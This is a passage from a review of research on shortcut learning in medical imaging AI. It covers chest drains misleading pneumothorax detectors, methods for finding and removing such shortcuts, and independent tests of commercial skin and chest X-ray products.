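In Olesen and colleagues' Stanford sample, about half of both men and women with a collapsed lung had a drain. But among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one, so a drain was a less reliable clue in men. A rule that looked only for the drain would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. When the researchers adjusted the test set so that equal shares of men and women had drains, the difference in the model's AUC between the sexes was no longer statistically significant (p > 0.1, compared with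 p < 0.001 before).

A non-significant difference may still be real but small, and the groups also differed in other illnesses. But the result matters for fixing such a gap. A developer who assumed that differences between male and female bodies caused it might collect more X-rays of men, and the drains would still distort the model's results as much as before.

In the same search, the researchers noticed heart monitor cables in many images for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Nobody had listed the cables as a cue. The researchers labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst groups. Among patients without atelectasis, cables were visible in 95% of the images in the worst group and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. The model seems to have treated the cables as a sign of atelectasis. The algorithm had narrowed thousands of images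 down to a few hundred, and people recognised the cables when they looked at those.

### Outlining the disease in the training images

Rueckel and colleagues tried to prevent the problem during training by showing the model where the disease was. Medical students and radiologists traced the pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, and expert radiologists checked the outlines. The team, which included researchers from the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, designed a network that had to find this pocket before answering.

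They compared two prototypes on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The AUCs are for collapses on one side.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with a collapsed lung | 4,992 | 3,993 |
| Share of these with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUC, all patients | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUC, ill patients with tubes | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUC, ill patients without tubes | 0.601 | 0.831 |

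The gap between patients with and without tubes shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, although Algorithm 2 was trained on fewer examples of the disease. Detection improved most in untreated patients. For collapses wider than 1 cm, the effect of the tubes was no longer statistically significant.

The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Algorithm 2 was also trained on images from several more hospitals, and about 3% of its training images came from the hospital that supplied the test images. Algorithm 1 already had outlines for nearly half of its cases and still scored lower than the 0.778 that the team reports for older models trained without any. An experiment that changed only the outlines would be needed to measure their contribution. The bias also persisted for the smallest collapses, perhaps because many were too thin to trace and so were left out of the training set.

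Still, unlike most other remedies, outlining the disease doesn't require annotators to know which shortcut the model might otherwise learn. They have to know only what the disease looks like, which radiologists do. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that outlines could therefore suppress confounders nobody has found, though they tested only chest tubes. The method also requires a disease that people can outline. It would not have helped with the glaucoma models that responded to the size of the optic disc, because that misleading feature lies inside the outline.

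A different design avoids the need to correct the model afterwards. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a system that finds the lungs, then examines small patches of them, and also identifies chest tubes. They report comparable performance with and without tubes.

### Automatic searches in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods are intended to find groups of images on which a model performs poorly, even when nobody has recorded the relevant property. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects an enlarged heart in Stanford X-rays. They sorted the images into 15 groups using the model's output and a general description of each image from a separate network. The model's accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Splitting the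 patients by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

The method may explain part of this contrast. Because it sorts images partly by the model's output, it can group false alarms together even if they have little else in common. In a collection of skin images, it found a group of 721 harmless marks and 17 cancers on which the model was right only 5% of the time, so the model must have called over 90% of the harmless marks malignant. This finding is useful, but it does not tell a doctor which patients to worry about. The groups of chest X-rays did not match any recorded attribute either, so testers would know that the model fails on some patients but not which ones.

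Written reports can supply names for the features that misclassified images share. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, deliberately trained pneumothorax models on data in which tubes and other devices were linked to the absence of disease. Their method groups the images, then identifies words that are more common in the reports of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified patients. It consistently identified "tube" and "line".

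The groups were less precise. On average, 54% to 64% of the ten images most typical of the worst group came from the patients the researchers had set the model up to fail, depending on the information the method used. Those patients already accounted for 47% of all the errors. The method did worse when the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, and only three of its seven versions beat the share among all errors. This is a serious limitation for chest X-rays, because their public labels contain many mistakes.

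Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, take the opposite approach and choose the attributes beforehand. Their method, CAPRA, estimates attributes such as age, sex or image quality from the image itself, then corrects those estimates using a small set of patients whose attributes are known. For photographs of the retina, labels for 2% to 5% of the data gave most of the benefit. The resulting groups have names that a doctor can understand. CAPRA can make up for missing records of an attribute, but only if someone has thought to include that attribute. For chest X-rays the attributes were sex, age and the direction of the image, so it would have missed a drain.

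Some failures may not match anything a radiologist could name. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) clustered images by how much of each consists of broad shading and how much of fine detail, without using patient information or the model's internal numbers. For fluid around the lungs in NIH images, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.87 in every group defined by age, sex or view, but 0.645 in the worst group their method found.

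That group appears to be the set of outliers, which the researchers made by merging all clusters with fewer than ten images. The 0.645 matches this set's score. Its images all have unusual profiles, but not necessarily similar ones, and neither the images nor the patients' details readily explained the failures. In two of the nine comparisons at other hospitals, the model did better on the outliers than on the rest. A hospital could use the method to warn staff that an image is unusual, but they would not know from the warning what to fix.

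*CB-SLICE* (2026) can explain each weak group in words, but only for networks that first translate an image into named concepts and base their answer on those. Such networks are not opaque, whereas the narrowness argument is meant to make opaque models acceptable.

### What people can do once they know about the drain

Once somebody has identified the drain, there are several ways to reduce its influence. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, treat this as a calibration problem. Suppose that 75% of the patients with drains in the training data have a collapsed lung, but only 25% of those without drains do. A well-calibrated model has to score patients with drains higher. One can undo this by converting both groups' scores to what they would be if half of each group had a collapsed lung. A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.25 for a patient with a drain and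 0.75 for a patient without one.

Recalibration was tested on a network trained on data in which drains and disease were strongly linked. The network's AUC was 0.995 when all the patients with the disease had drains and none of the others did. When only the patients without the disease had drains, it was 0.23, far worse than guessing. After recalibration it was 0.73 in both cases. The network had evidently learned something about the disease too, but the drain had outweighed it in the original predictions. The correction requires staff or software to determine whether each new patient has a drain, and the test sets contained only 100 images.

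In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent correct for this shortcut. A clinician told the agent that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a small public collection and used it to label the NIH images. It then trained a pneumothorax model on data balanced by drain and disease, and took other measures against the shortcut. After adjusting for disease, the correlation between the model's output and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUC for patients without drains rose in all five test collections. In images from Nagoya, Japan, it rose from 0.701 to 0.898.

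The repair did not make the model reliable enough to use alone. At its default threshold, the model detects 68% of collapsed lungs in patients without drains, and the agent's instructions describe it as an aid to radiologists. Zhao and colleagues note that other shortcuts can be hard for even experienced clinicians to detect. They suggest that coding agents could search for shortcuts before training, but in their experiment the clinician already knew what to look for.

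## Experiments with planted shortcuts: can they be found and removed?

Zhao and colleagues' coding agent could correct for chest drains because a clinician had told it about them. Nobody knows exactly what a model trained on real X-rays relies on, so it is hard to judge from such cases whether a tool could have found the drains unaided. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model on these images and confirm that it relies on the mark. Then they test whether a tool detects this reliance, or whether a different training method prevents it.

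*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used this design on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The hand model classified a child's bone age into one of five categories. The researchers pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

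To confirm the reliance, the team took images without the tag that the model had placed in another category, added the tag and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They call this share the spurious score:

spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag | answer was something else without it).

They treated a model as relying on a mark if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and category. Anyone who suspects the tag can run this check without access to the model's parameters, but it is harder to alert someone who doesn't suspect it.

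### How a heat map works

Heat maps are the most common tool for this purpose. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, set out the arithmetic of one widely used kind, class activation mapping. The last layers of the network divide the image into a coarse grid and record how strongly each of many learned patterns is present in each region. Let F_c(r) be the strength of pattern c in region r, and let w_c be the weight the network gives that pattern when it scores a diagnosis. The heat in region r is

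A(r) = Σ_c w_c F_c(r),

and the network's score for the diagnosis is the average of A over all regions. The software then sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1 and stretches the grid over the image.

In an invented example, an image has four regions and the model uses two patterns. The first pattern responds to hospital tags and has a weight of 2, and the second responds to consolidated lung and has a weight of 1. One region contains a tag (strength 3) and another contains consolidation (strength 4). The tag region's heat is 2 × 3 = 6, the lung region's is 1 × 4 = 4, and the other two regions have none. The score is the average over all four regions, 10/4 = 2.5. After rescaling, the tag region is at 1 and the lung region at 0.67, so a viewer would see that the tag mattered more.

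If all the strengths were a hundred times smaller, the score would be 0.025 but the map would look the same, because rescaling sets the hottest region to 1.

The four kinds of heat map that Adebayo and colleagues tested start from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. One of them, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added, which makes the map less speckled.

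### Heat maps and a tag nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four kinds of heat map for the hand X-rays with the tag.

| Heat maps compared | Similarity | A useful tool would give |
|---|---|---|
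| Tag-reliant model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | A high value |
| Normal model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | A low value |
| Tag-reliant and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | A low value |

When the model relies on the tag, someone who suspects this and looks at tagged images will see the tag light up on the heat map (first row). But the tag lights up almost as clearly when the model ignores it (second row), so a heat map can raise a false alarm. With the blurred background, none of the four kinds of heat map reliably revealed the model's reliance on it, even when the team knew what to look for.

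The last row covers the case where an engineer has only untagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the engineer would get no warning from the maps. Their figures support this less clearly than the conclusion implies, because three of the four kinds of map scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the two models' maps did differ. But that difference would be of little use to the engineer, who has only one model and no normal version to compare it with.

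The team also tested how people use explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heat maps, a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or a concept test. In a concept test, the user supplies examples of a feature, such as a tag, and the software measures how strongly the model's output depends on it.

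When the model relied on a planted shortcut and nobody had warned the participants, the median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants warned about possible shortcuts, only those with the concept test rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Those with heat maps still gave it a 3. Because the task involved dogs, the study is weaker evidence about radiologists, who know what a hospital tag is and where a disease should appear.

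*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some kinds of explanation may reveal a shortcut the user does not know about. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on the same task.

Heat maps can also be used in training. Batchuluun and colleagues train a second network to distinguish a chest X-ray classifier's heat maps from outlines of the lungs, and train the classifier to produce maps that the second network labels as outlines. They report that the maps became more concentrated on the lungs. This is weak evidence that the classifier stopped using shortcuts, because it was trained to produce such maps. A model that uses only the lungs can still identify the hospital an X-ray came from, as Dack and Dai's networks did.

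### Searching for a named attribute

Later tools measure a model's reliance on shortcuts across a whole set of images, so nobody has to judge maps one at a time. In December 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduced OSCAR, which compares the model under test with two others. One is trained to make the same diagnosis, using data in which a chosen attribute, such as sex, is balanced between ill and healthy patients. The other is trained to recognise the attribute itself.

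For each model, the software computes heat maps, divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their typical importance. It then removes from the tested and attribute models' rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict. If the two remainders correlate, the tested model gives extra weight to the regions that help identify a patient's sex.

The OSCAR team planted a correlation instead of a mark, using a training set of 10,000 Stanford X-rays in which, with 50 exceptions, the patients with fluid around the lungs were women and the others were men. The correlation between the remainders was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image, and fell towards zero as they added exceptions. It was 0.89 for a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

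Users of OSCAR must name the attribute and have it recorded for enough patients to train the two extra models, but they do not need to know where in the image the cue lies. This is useful for an attribute like sex, which leaves traces all over a chest X-ray. But the team did not need OSCAR to see that something was wrong. When they split a balanced test set by sex and diagnosis, one of the biased models was right for only 26% of patients in its worst group.

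SHORTKIT-ML, a software package from April 2026, analyzes the list of numbers that a network computes for each image. It combines more than 20 detection methods, most of which check whether those numbers still reveal an attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. To test the package, its developers generated lists of random numbers for two groups and made a few positions differ on average by a known amount. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, five of 12 methods flagged a shortcut, and with 0.8 or more, eight did. Three of the 12 flagged a shortcut even when none had been planted. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these false alarms.

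That rule does not carry over well to real X-rays. In the Boston collection, only five or six of 13 methods detected patients' sex, fewer than the seven the rule requires. Yet a simple classifier could identify sex almost perfectly from one network's numbers, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.99. The same kind of classifier missed race, although other methods in the package detected it.

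A more basic problem is that most of these methods test whether a model encodes information, not whether it relies on it, which can be misleading. In the OSCAR experiments, a simple classifier could recover sex from the internal numbers of both the biased model (AUC 0.924) and the balanced model (AUC 0.909), although only the biased model relied heavily on sex. *SHORTKIT-ML* acknowledges this limit and describes a detection as a sign of possible risk that calls for further investigation.

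### Changing how much the network knows about age

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) avoid the difficulty by varying how clearly a network encodes an attribute and measuring how its answers change. They trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in NIH X-rays and added a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, the corrections from this output can make the shared layers represent age more clearly or, with the sign reversed, less clearly. They compared 125 models, using 25 settings with five random starts each.

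They measured how strongly a model encoded age by testing how well a simple predictor could estimate age from the model's internal numbers. A network trained specifically to estimate age was off by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the average age every time was off by 13.6 years. Estimates from the ordinary disease model were off by 11.9 years, so it had picked up some information about age without being trained to. They then measured how steeply each model's detection and false-alarm rates changed with patients' age. The test indicates a shortcut if the models that encode age more clearly also have error rates that vary more with age.

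The team checked the test on data in which they had strengthened or weakened the shortcut. To strengthen it, they dropped older patients without fluid and younger patients with it until those with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without. In these biased data, the rank correlation between the error in estimating age and the unevenness of the model's results was −0.67, so models with larger age errors tended to have more even results. In balanced data, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant. In the original data, where the groups were three years apart, it was −0.22 (p = 0.016), which the team counts as a weak shortcut.

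Models that encoded age equally well could differ greatly in how much their performance changed with age. Among models with an age error of about nine years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a model that classifies skin conditions used age as a shortcut. The model was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, and acne patients in the training data were 19 years younger on average, which made this seem likely. But changing how clearly the network encoded age had no significant effect (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). The researchers suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people. These would call for other remedies, such as adding more images of older patients with acne.

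The two verdicts depend on a small difference, since the weak shortcut in the chest X-rays had a correlation of −0.22. The researchers also state that their test does not measure how strong a shortcut is or how much harm it does. Running the test requires recorded ages and retraining the model many times, so a hospital that has bought a finished product cannot run it.

### Separating the disease from the shortcut

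If developers know about a shortcut, they can try to keep it out of the part of the network that makes the diagnosis. This is the aim of feature disentanglement, which Müller and Berens tested in a benchmark published in February 2026. Their networks reduce each image to four numbers. Two of them, z₁, feed the diagnosis, and the other two, z₂, feed a prediction of the shortcut. Training minimises

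L = L_class + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where L_class is the average cross-entropy loss for the two predictions, D measures how much the two pairs of numbers depend on each other, and λ sets how much weight that dependence receives.

The methods differ mainly in D. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The mutual information method trains an extra network to estimate how much information z₁ carries about z₂. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the overall distributions of the two pairs. Müller and Berens also tested adversarial training, which has no separate z₂. A second classifier learns to predict the shortcut from the network's internal numbers, and the network learns to make that prediction fail. The simplest method was rebalancing, which trains the network more often on the rare combinations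 of disease and shortcut.

In one experiment, the disease was fluid around the lungs in Stanford X-rays and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In another, the disease was drusen, deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was a filter that removed a narrow band of detail from the scan, to imitate an effect of the scanner. Disease and shortcut went together in 95% of the training images. The inverted test reversed this pairing in 95% of its images. The last column gives how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from z₁, where 50% is chance.

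| Method | Chest AUC, ordinary test | Chest AUC, inverted test | Retina AUC, inverted test | Sex readable from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
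| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

(For adversarial training, the last column refers to the network's single set of internal numbers.)

The uncorrected retina model had an AUC of 0.99 on the original test scans, none of which had the filter. Its AUC fell to 0.92 when the testers applied the filter to half of the scans regardless of disease, and to 0.74 when they applied it mostly to healthy eyes. A hospital whose scanners did not produce the filter's effect would have had no reason to doubt the model, but the model would have performed worse once the hospital bought a scanner that did.

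Rebalancing produced most of the improvement on the chest X-rays. Adding distance correlation raised the inverted score only from 0.84 to 0.85, far less than the variation between training runs. It also removed much more information about sex from z₁, which Müller and Berens treat as a difference in quality that AUC does not capture. They may be right, and on the retina scans the combination was clearly better than rebalancing alone. But given the work on encoding, it is risky to assume that the rebalanced chest model uses whatever information about sex it still contains.

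Maximum mean discrepancy did poorly, which Müller and Berens tentatively attribute to its sensitivity to the distribution of the features. Judging from the formula, a simpler reason may be that it compares the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂, so it would be close to zero even if z₂ were an exact copy of z₁. Minimizing it therefore does not make the two independent. When Müller and Berens combined it with rebalancing on the retina scans, a classifier could identify the filter from z₁ 96% of the time, compared with 84% for the uncorrected network.

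Of the better methods, mutual information took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and 2 for rebalancing alone. All of the better methods need every training image to be labeled for the shortcut. They often helped only a little when correlations were weaker, and on the retina scans they helped only when disease and filter coincided in about 90% of cases or more.

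### Learning from a teacher that never saw the mark

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a method that does not need such labels for the whole training set. They first examined where in a network a shortcut takes effect. They planted one of three marks in Stanford X-rays of collapsed lungs: faint random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. After training, they attached a simple classifier to each layer and measured the classifier's confidence by how far its output was from 0.5.

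The noise made the network overconfident from the earliest layers. The squares did so mainly in later layers, probably because recognising a shape takes more steps than recognising a texture. The researchers concluded that correcting only the network's final answer is too late.

Their remedy uses two networks. A "teacher" learns from a fifth of the images, which contain no planted marks, and a "student" learns from the other four fifths, which do. The student learns the labels and also learns to match the teacher's predictions layer by layer. The gap in the table is the share of collapsed lungs the model detects when the mark agrees with the training pattern, minus the share it detects when the mark contradicts that pattern. A gap of 1 means the model detects every collapsed lung in the first case and none in the second.

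| Training | Gap, noise | Gap, fixed square | Gap, random square | AUC at another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On images without marks | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| On marked images, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46–0.69 |
| On marked images, teacher guides final answer only | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 | Not reported |
| On marked images, teacher guides the layers too | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.73–0.76 |

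The third row is the best evidence in these experiments that access to a network's inner layers helps to repair it. Training the student network to match the teacher's final answers left large gaps, while training it to match the teacher's intermediate layers removed most of the effect of the squares. The method also needs few clean images. With skin photographs, a teacher trained on only 56 images reduced the bias substantially.

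Those images must be almost free of shortcuts, however. When noise or a fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs, the student got noticeably worse. A square in random places did little harm even at 15%. Developers therefore most need to remove the marks that a network learns most easily. Boland and colleagues advise looking first for treatment devices, hospital logos and other obvious markings.

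In their experiment, "clean" meant free of planted marks. Olesen and colleagues sampled the same Stanford collection and found that about half of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. A teacher trained on such images could learn to rely on drains and pass that reliance on to the student, and the gaps in the table would not show it. Outlining the disease, as Rueckel and colleagues did in Munich, depends less on someone first noticing every misleading object.

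### What access to the interior adds

In all of these experiments, anyone who knew about the planted shortcut could detect it from the model's answers alone. Errors appeared when researchers added the tag, reversed the pairing or split the results into groups. None of the experiments produced a failure that could be found only by inspecting the network. Such a failure would count strongly against the narrowness argument.

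Inspection has so far rarely found shortcuts that nobody had thought of, which are the ones outside tests are worst at catching. Heat maps were little help in detecting an unsuspected tag, and OSCAR, SHORTKIT-ML and the test by Brown and colleagues all start from an attribute the user has chosen. The most promising exception is clustering a model's internal numbers, which separated patients with drains from those without, though people still had to look at the images to recognise the drains.

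Boland and colleagues suggest that unusual confidence in a network's early layers could also serve as a warning. In principle, developers could use it without already suspecting a particular shortcut. But Boland and colleagues identified unusual confidence by comparing the network with one trained on the same images without the marks. Developers who could make this comparison for a real shortcut would already have solved most of the problem.

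Inspection has been more useful once a problem is known. It helped show that the problem in chest X-rays came from a weak age shortcut, while the one in acne had some other cause, and it made the teacher's corrections more effective. These uses matter to developers who can retrain their networks, but a hospital with a finished product can usually examine only the product's answers.

### From planted marks to real ones

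Planted shortcuts are mostly easier to study than real ones. They are often almost perfectly linked with the diagnosis, and their effect shrinks quickly when the link weakens. When Boland and colleagues reduced the link from 100% to 75%, the gap for the fixed square in a network without a teacher fell from 1.00 to 0.39. At 75%, the teacher reduced the gap for noise only from 0.45 to 0.36. In synthetic brain scans where a subtler distortion of anatomy matched the label 65% of the time, the teacher reduced the gap but did not close it.

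Researchers also usually plant one shortcut at a time. Boland and colleagues had good results with two at once, but real images may contain many. A network that can no longer use one shortcut may start using another, as Hill found with knee X-rays and as Müller and Berens acknowledge. A planted square has no medical meaning, so removing its influence doesn't remove any signs of disease. But age and sex affect both the chance of disease and the appearance of the body, so a method that erases them may also erase real signs. Brown and colleagues saw a hint of this in the original chest data, where reducing the age information in the network made its results slightly more even but lowered its accuracy.

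The approach has had some success with shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that marks where surgeons can safely cut during keyhole gallbladder removal. Surgeons mostly hold their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so the model could learn to find the zone by following the equipment. This would be most dangerous with an inexperienced surgeon, because the area the model marks as safe might move with a misplaced instrument. The images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but that variety offers little protection against the shortcut when surgeons everywhere work this way.

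The team tested the model without examining its internals. In 23 short video clips, they found pairs of frames in which the instruments had moved but the background had hardly changed, and measured how well the model's zones matched between the two frames. After they retrained the model with pictures of instruments pasted in random places, the match improved by 4 percentage points on average and by 9 in the least consistent cases.

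To test the effect of lighting, Protserov and colleagues artificially brightened parts of the image. Before retraining, up to 5% of the pixels the model had marked as dangerous could switch to safe when the brightening fell in the safe zone. After retraining with similar brightening, the figure was 1.5%. The instrument result is more convincing because that test used real movements during operations, whereas the lighting test used the same kind of artificial change as the retraining.

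## Tests of commercial products against known shortcuts

Researchers built most of the models discussed so far, often quickly and from public images. Companies that sell diagnostic software have more images and money, and more to lose, so their products might not rely on the same shortcuts. Outsiders can test this by choosing which images to run through the software.

### Surgical ink and scale bars

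Moleanalyzer-Pro, the network that surgical ink misled in the experiment D'Amour and colleagues cited, was already on sale in Europe. Julia Winkler and colleagues describe the experiment in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The product was made by the German company FotoFinder and scores images from a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, for signs of melanoma.

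The team photographed 130 pigmented spots (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, and made cropped versions that left out the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
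| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink cut the specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, far more than chance would explain. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, a difference of one melanoma. The AUC fell only slightly because the ink raised scores for harmless moles and melanomas alike, which mostly preserved their ranking but pushed many harmless moles over the threshold. Cropping out the ink gave better results than leaving the skin unmarked, so cropping must have helped in another way too, perhaps by making the mole fill more of the picture.

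The product did not need the ink to find melanomas, since it caught 22 of 23 without it. The Mount Sinai hip model, by contrast, lost almost all its predictive ability once the testers matched patients on the confounders. A clinic can avoid the ink problem by photographing the skin before anyone draws on it, but it has to know that ink affects the product's result.

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested the same product on images with scale bars, the small rulers that some dermatoscopes add. They digitally placed bars from six manufacturers on photographs of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the bars cut it to between 0% and 43.9%, so with at least one of them the product flagged every harmless mole. The lowest AUC was 0.520, close to guessing.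 The other two bars did not significantly reduce specificity, and a clinic could not have predicted from the ink experiment which bars to avoid.

Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2026) report in *Domänenübergreifende diagnostische Genauigkeit eines DL‐CNN* that the product's software now crops images to reduce the influence of ink and dark borders. Their study compared dermatoscope images with ordinary close-up photographs of the same 350 spots, so it does not show how well cropping works against ink. The product missed 8 of 106 melanomas in the dermatoscope images and 38 in the close-ups. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.31 raised the share of all cancers it caught in close-ups from 60.5% to 69.7%, still well below the 88.2% for dermatoscope images.

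The close-up result is weak evidence against the narrowness argument because the product was trained only on dermatoscope images. Robbins would say it was used outside its envelope. But the product still returned an ordinary-looking score for each close-up, so the user would have to know which images fall outside the envelope.

### The same skin product in Queensland

Moleanalyzer-Pro performed much worse in Australian tests that used only its intended type of image. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested it at two skin cancer clinics in Queensland. Doctors photographed 373 suspicious spots before removing them, and a laboratory found melanoma in 114. The product flagged 63% of the melanomas and 46% of the other spots. Its AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other.

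The product's flags were of little use to a doctor. About 31% of all the spots were melanomas, compared with only about 38% of the flagged spots.

Miller and colleagues list European and American studies of the same product with sensitivities of 82% to 97% and specificities of 79% to 89%. In an earlier paper, *Implementation of artificial intelligence for the detection of cutaneous melanoma*, the team reported other researchers' suggestion that FotoFinder, the German company, had trained the product on skin without much sun damage. The company was adjusting the network and receiving images of sun-damaged skin. This explanation remains a guess because nobody had compared the product on damaged and undamaged skin.

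The Queensland cases may also have been harder. Experienced doctors had already dismissed the spots that were obviously harmless, and none of the melanomas was more than a millimetre thick. Three quarters of them had not yet grown beyond the top layer of skin. A product can score much lower on such cases without using any shortcut. But these are the cases on which a doctor might want a second opinion, so the low score matters whatever its cause.

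The two clinics' results were almost the same, so comparing them would not have exposed a problem. The low scores themselves were the warning, and Miller and colleagues needed a biopsy of every spot to calculate them.

Another product, DERM from Skin Analytics, has a better record across sites. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review, gives results for two versions at two sites in the United Kingdom. The newer version flagged all 58 melanomas at one site and all 18 at the other, and correctly left 81% and 80% of the other spots unflagged. These results are consistent, but finding all 18 melanomas is still compatible with a miss rate of about 15%.

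The wider evidence on skin products is also fairly favourable. Practical Dermatology's *Prospective Data Show Comparable Performance Between AI and Dermatologists* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis in which AI systems detected melanoma about as well as dermatologists. It lists a high risk of bias and limited generalisability as barriers to routine use.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

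Annalise CXR, a chest X-ray product that reports up to 124 findings, passed a test for the shortcut that Oakden-Rayner had found in the copy of CheXNet. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 examinations from a private Australian radiology practice and the public Boston collection. Three chest radiologists labelled each examination, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports.

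The specialists separated simple collapses from tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and the structures around it towards the other side of the chest. The table gives AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Examinations | Simple: cases | Simple: AUC | Tension: cases | Tension: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 (0.976–0.986) | 49 | 0.997 (0.995–0.999) |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 (0.979–0.992) | 39 | 0.998 (0.997–0.999) |
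| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 (0.977–0.989) | 44 | 0.998 (0.997–0.999) |
| No fractures | 130 | 0.979 (0.972–0.986) | 45 | 0.997 (0.995–0.999) |
| Patient not upright | 64 | 0.968 (0.954–0.980) | 19 | 0.995 (0.990–0.999) |

Before running the analysis, Seah and colleagues decided that a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 would matter to doctors. That limit is generous for such an accurate product, since a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. The result does not depend on this limit, because for simple collapses the AUC on images without drains was 0.005 higher than the overall figure, with an interval for the difference, adjusted for the number of comparisons, of −0.002 to 0.011.

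The test could have exposed a strong reliance on drains, because drains were a useful clue in these images. The published counts imply that 101 of the 166 patients with a simple collapse had a drain, compared with 179 of the 2,391 others. A rule based only on whether a drain was present would therefore have an AUC of about 0.77 on all patients and 0.50 on those without drains, a drop that Annalise CXR did not show.

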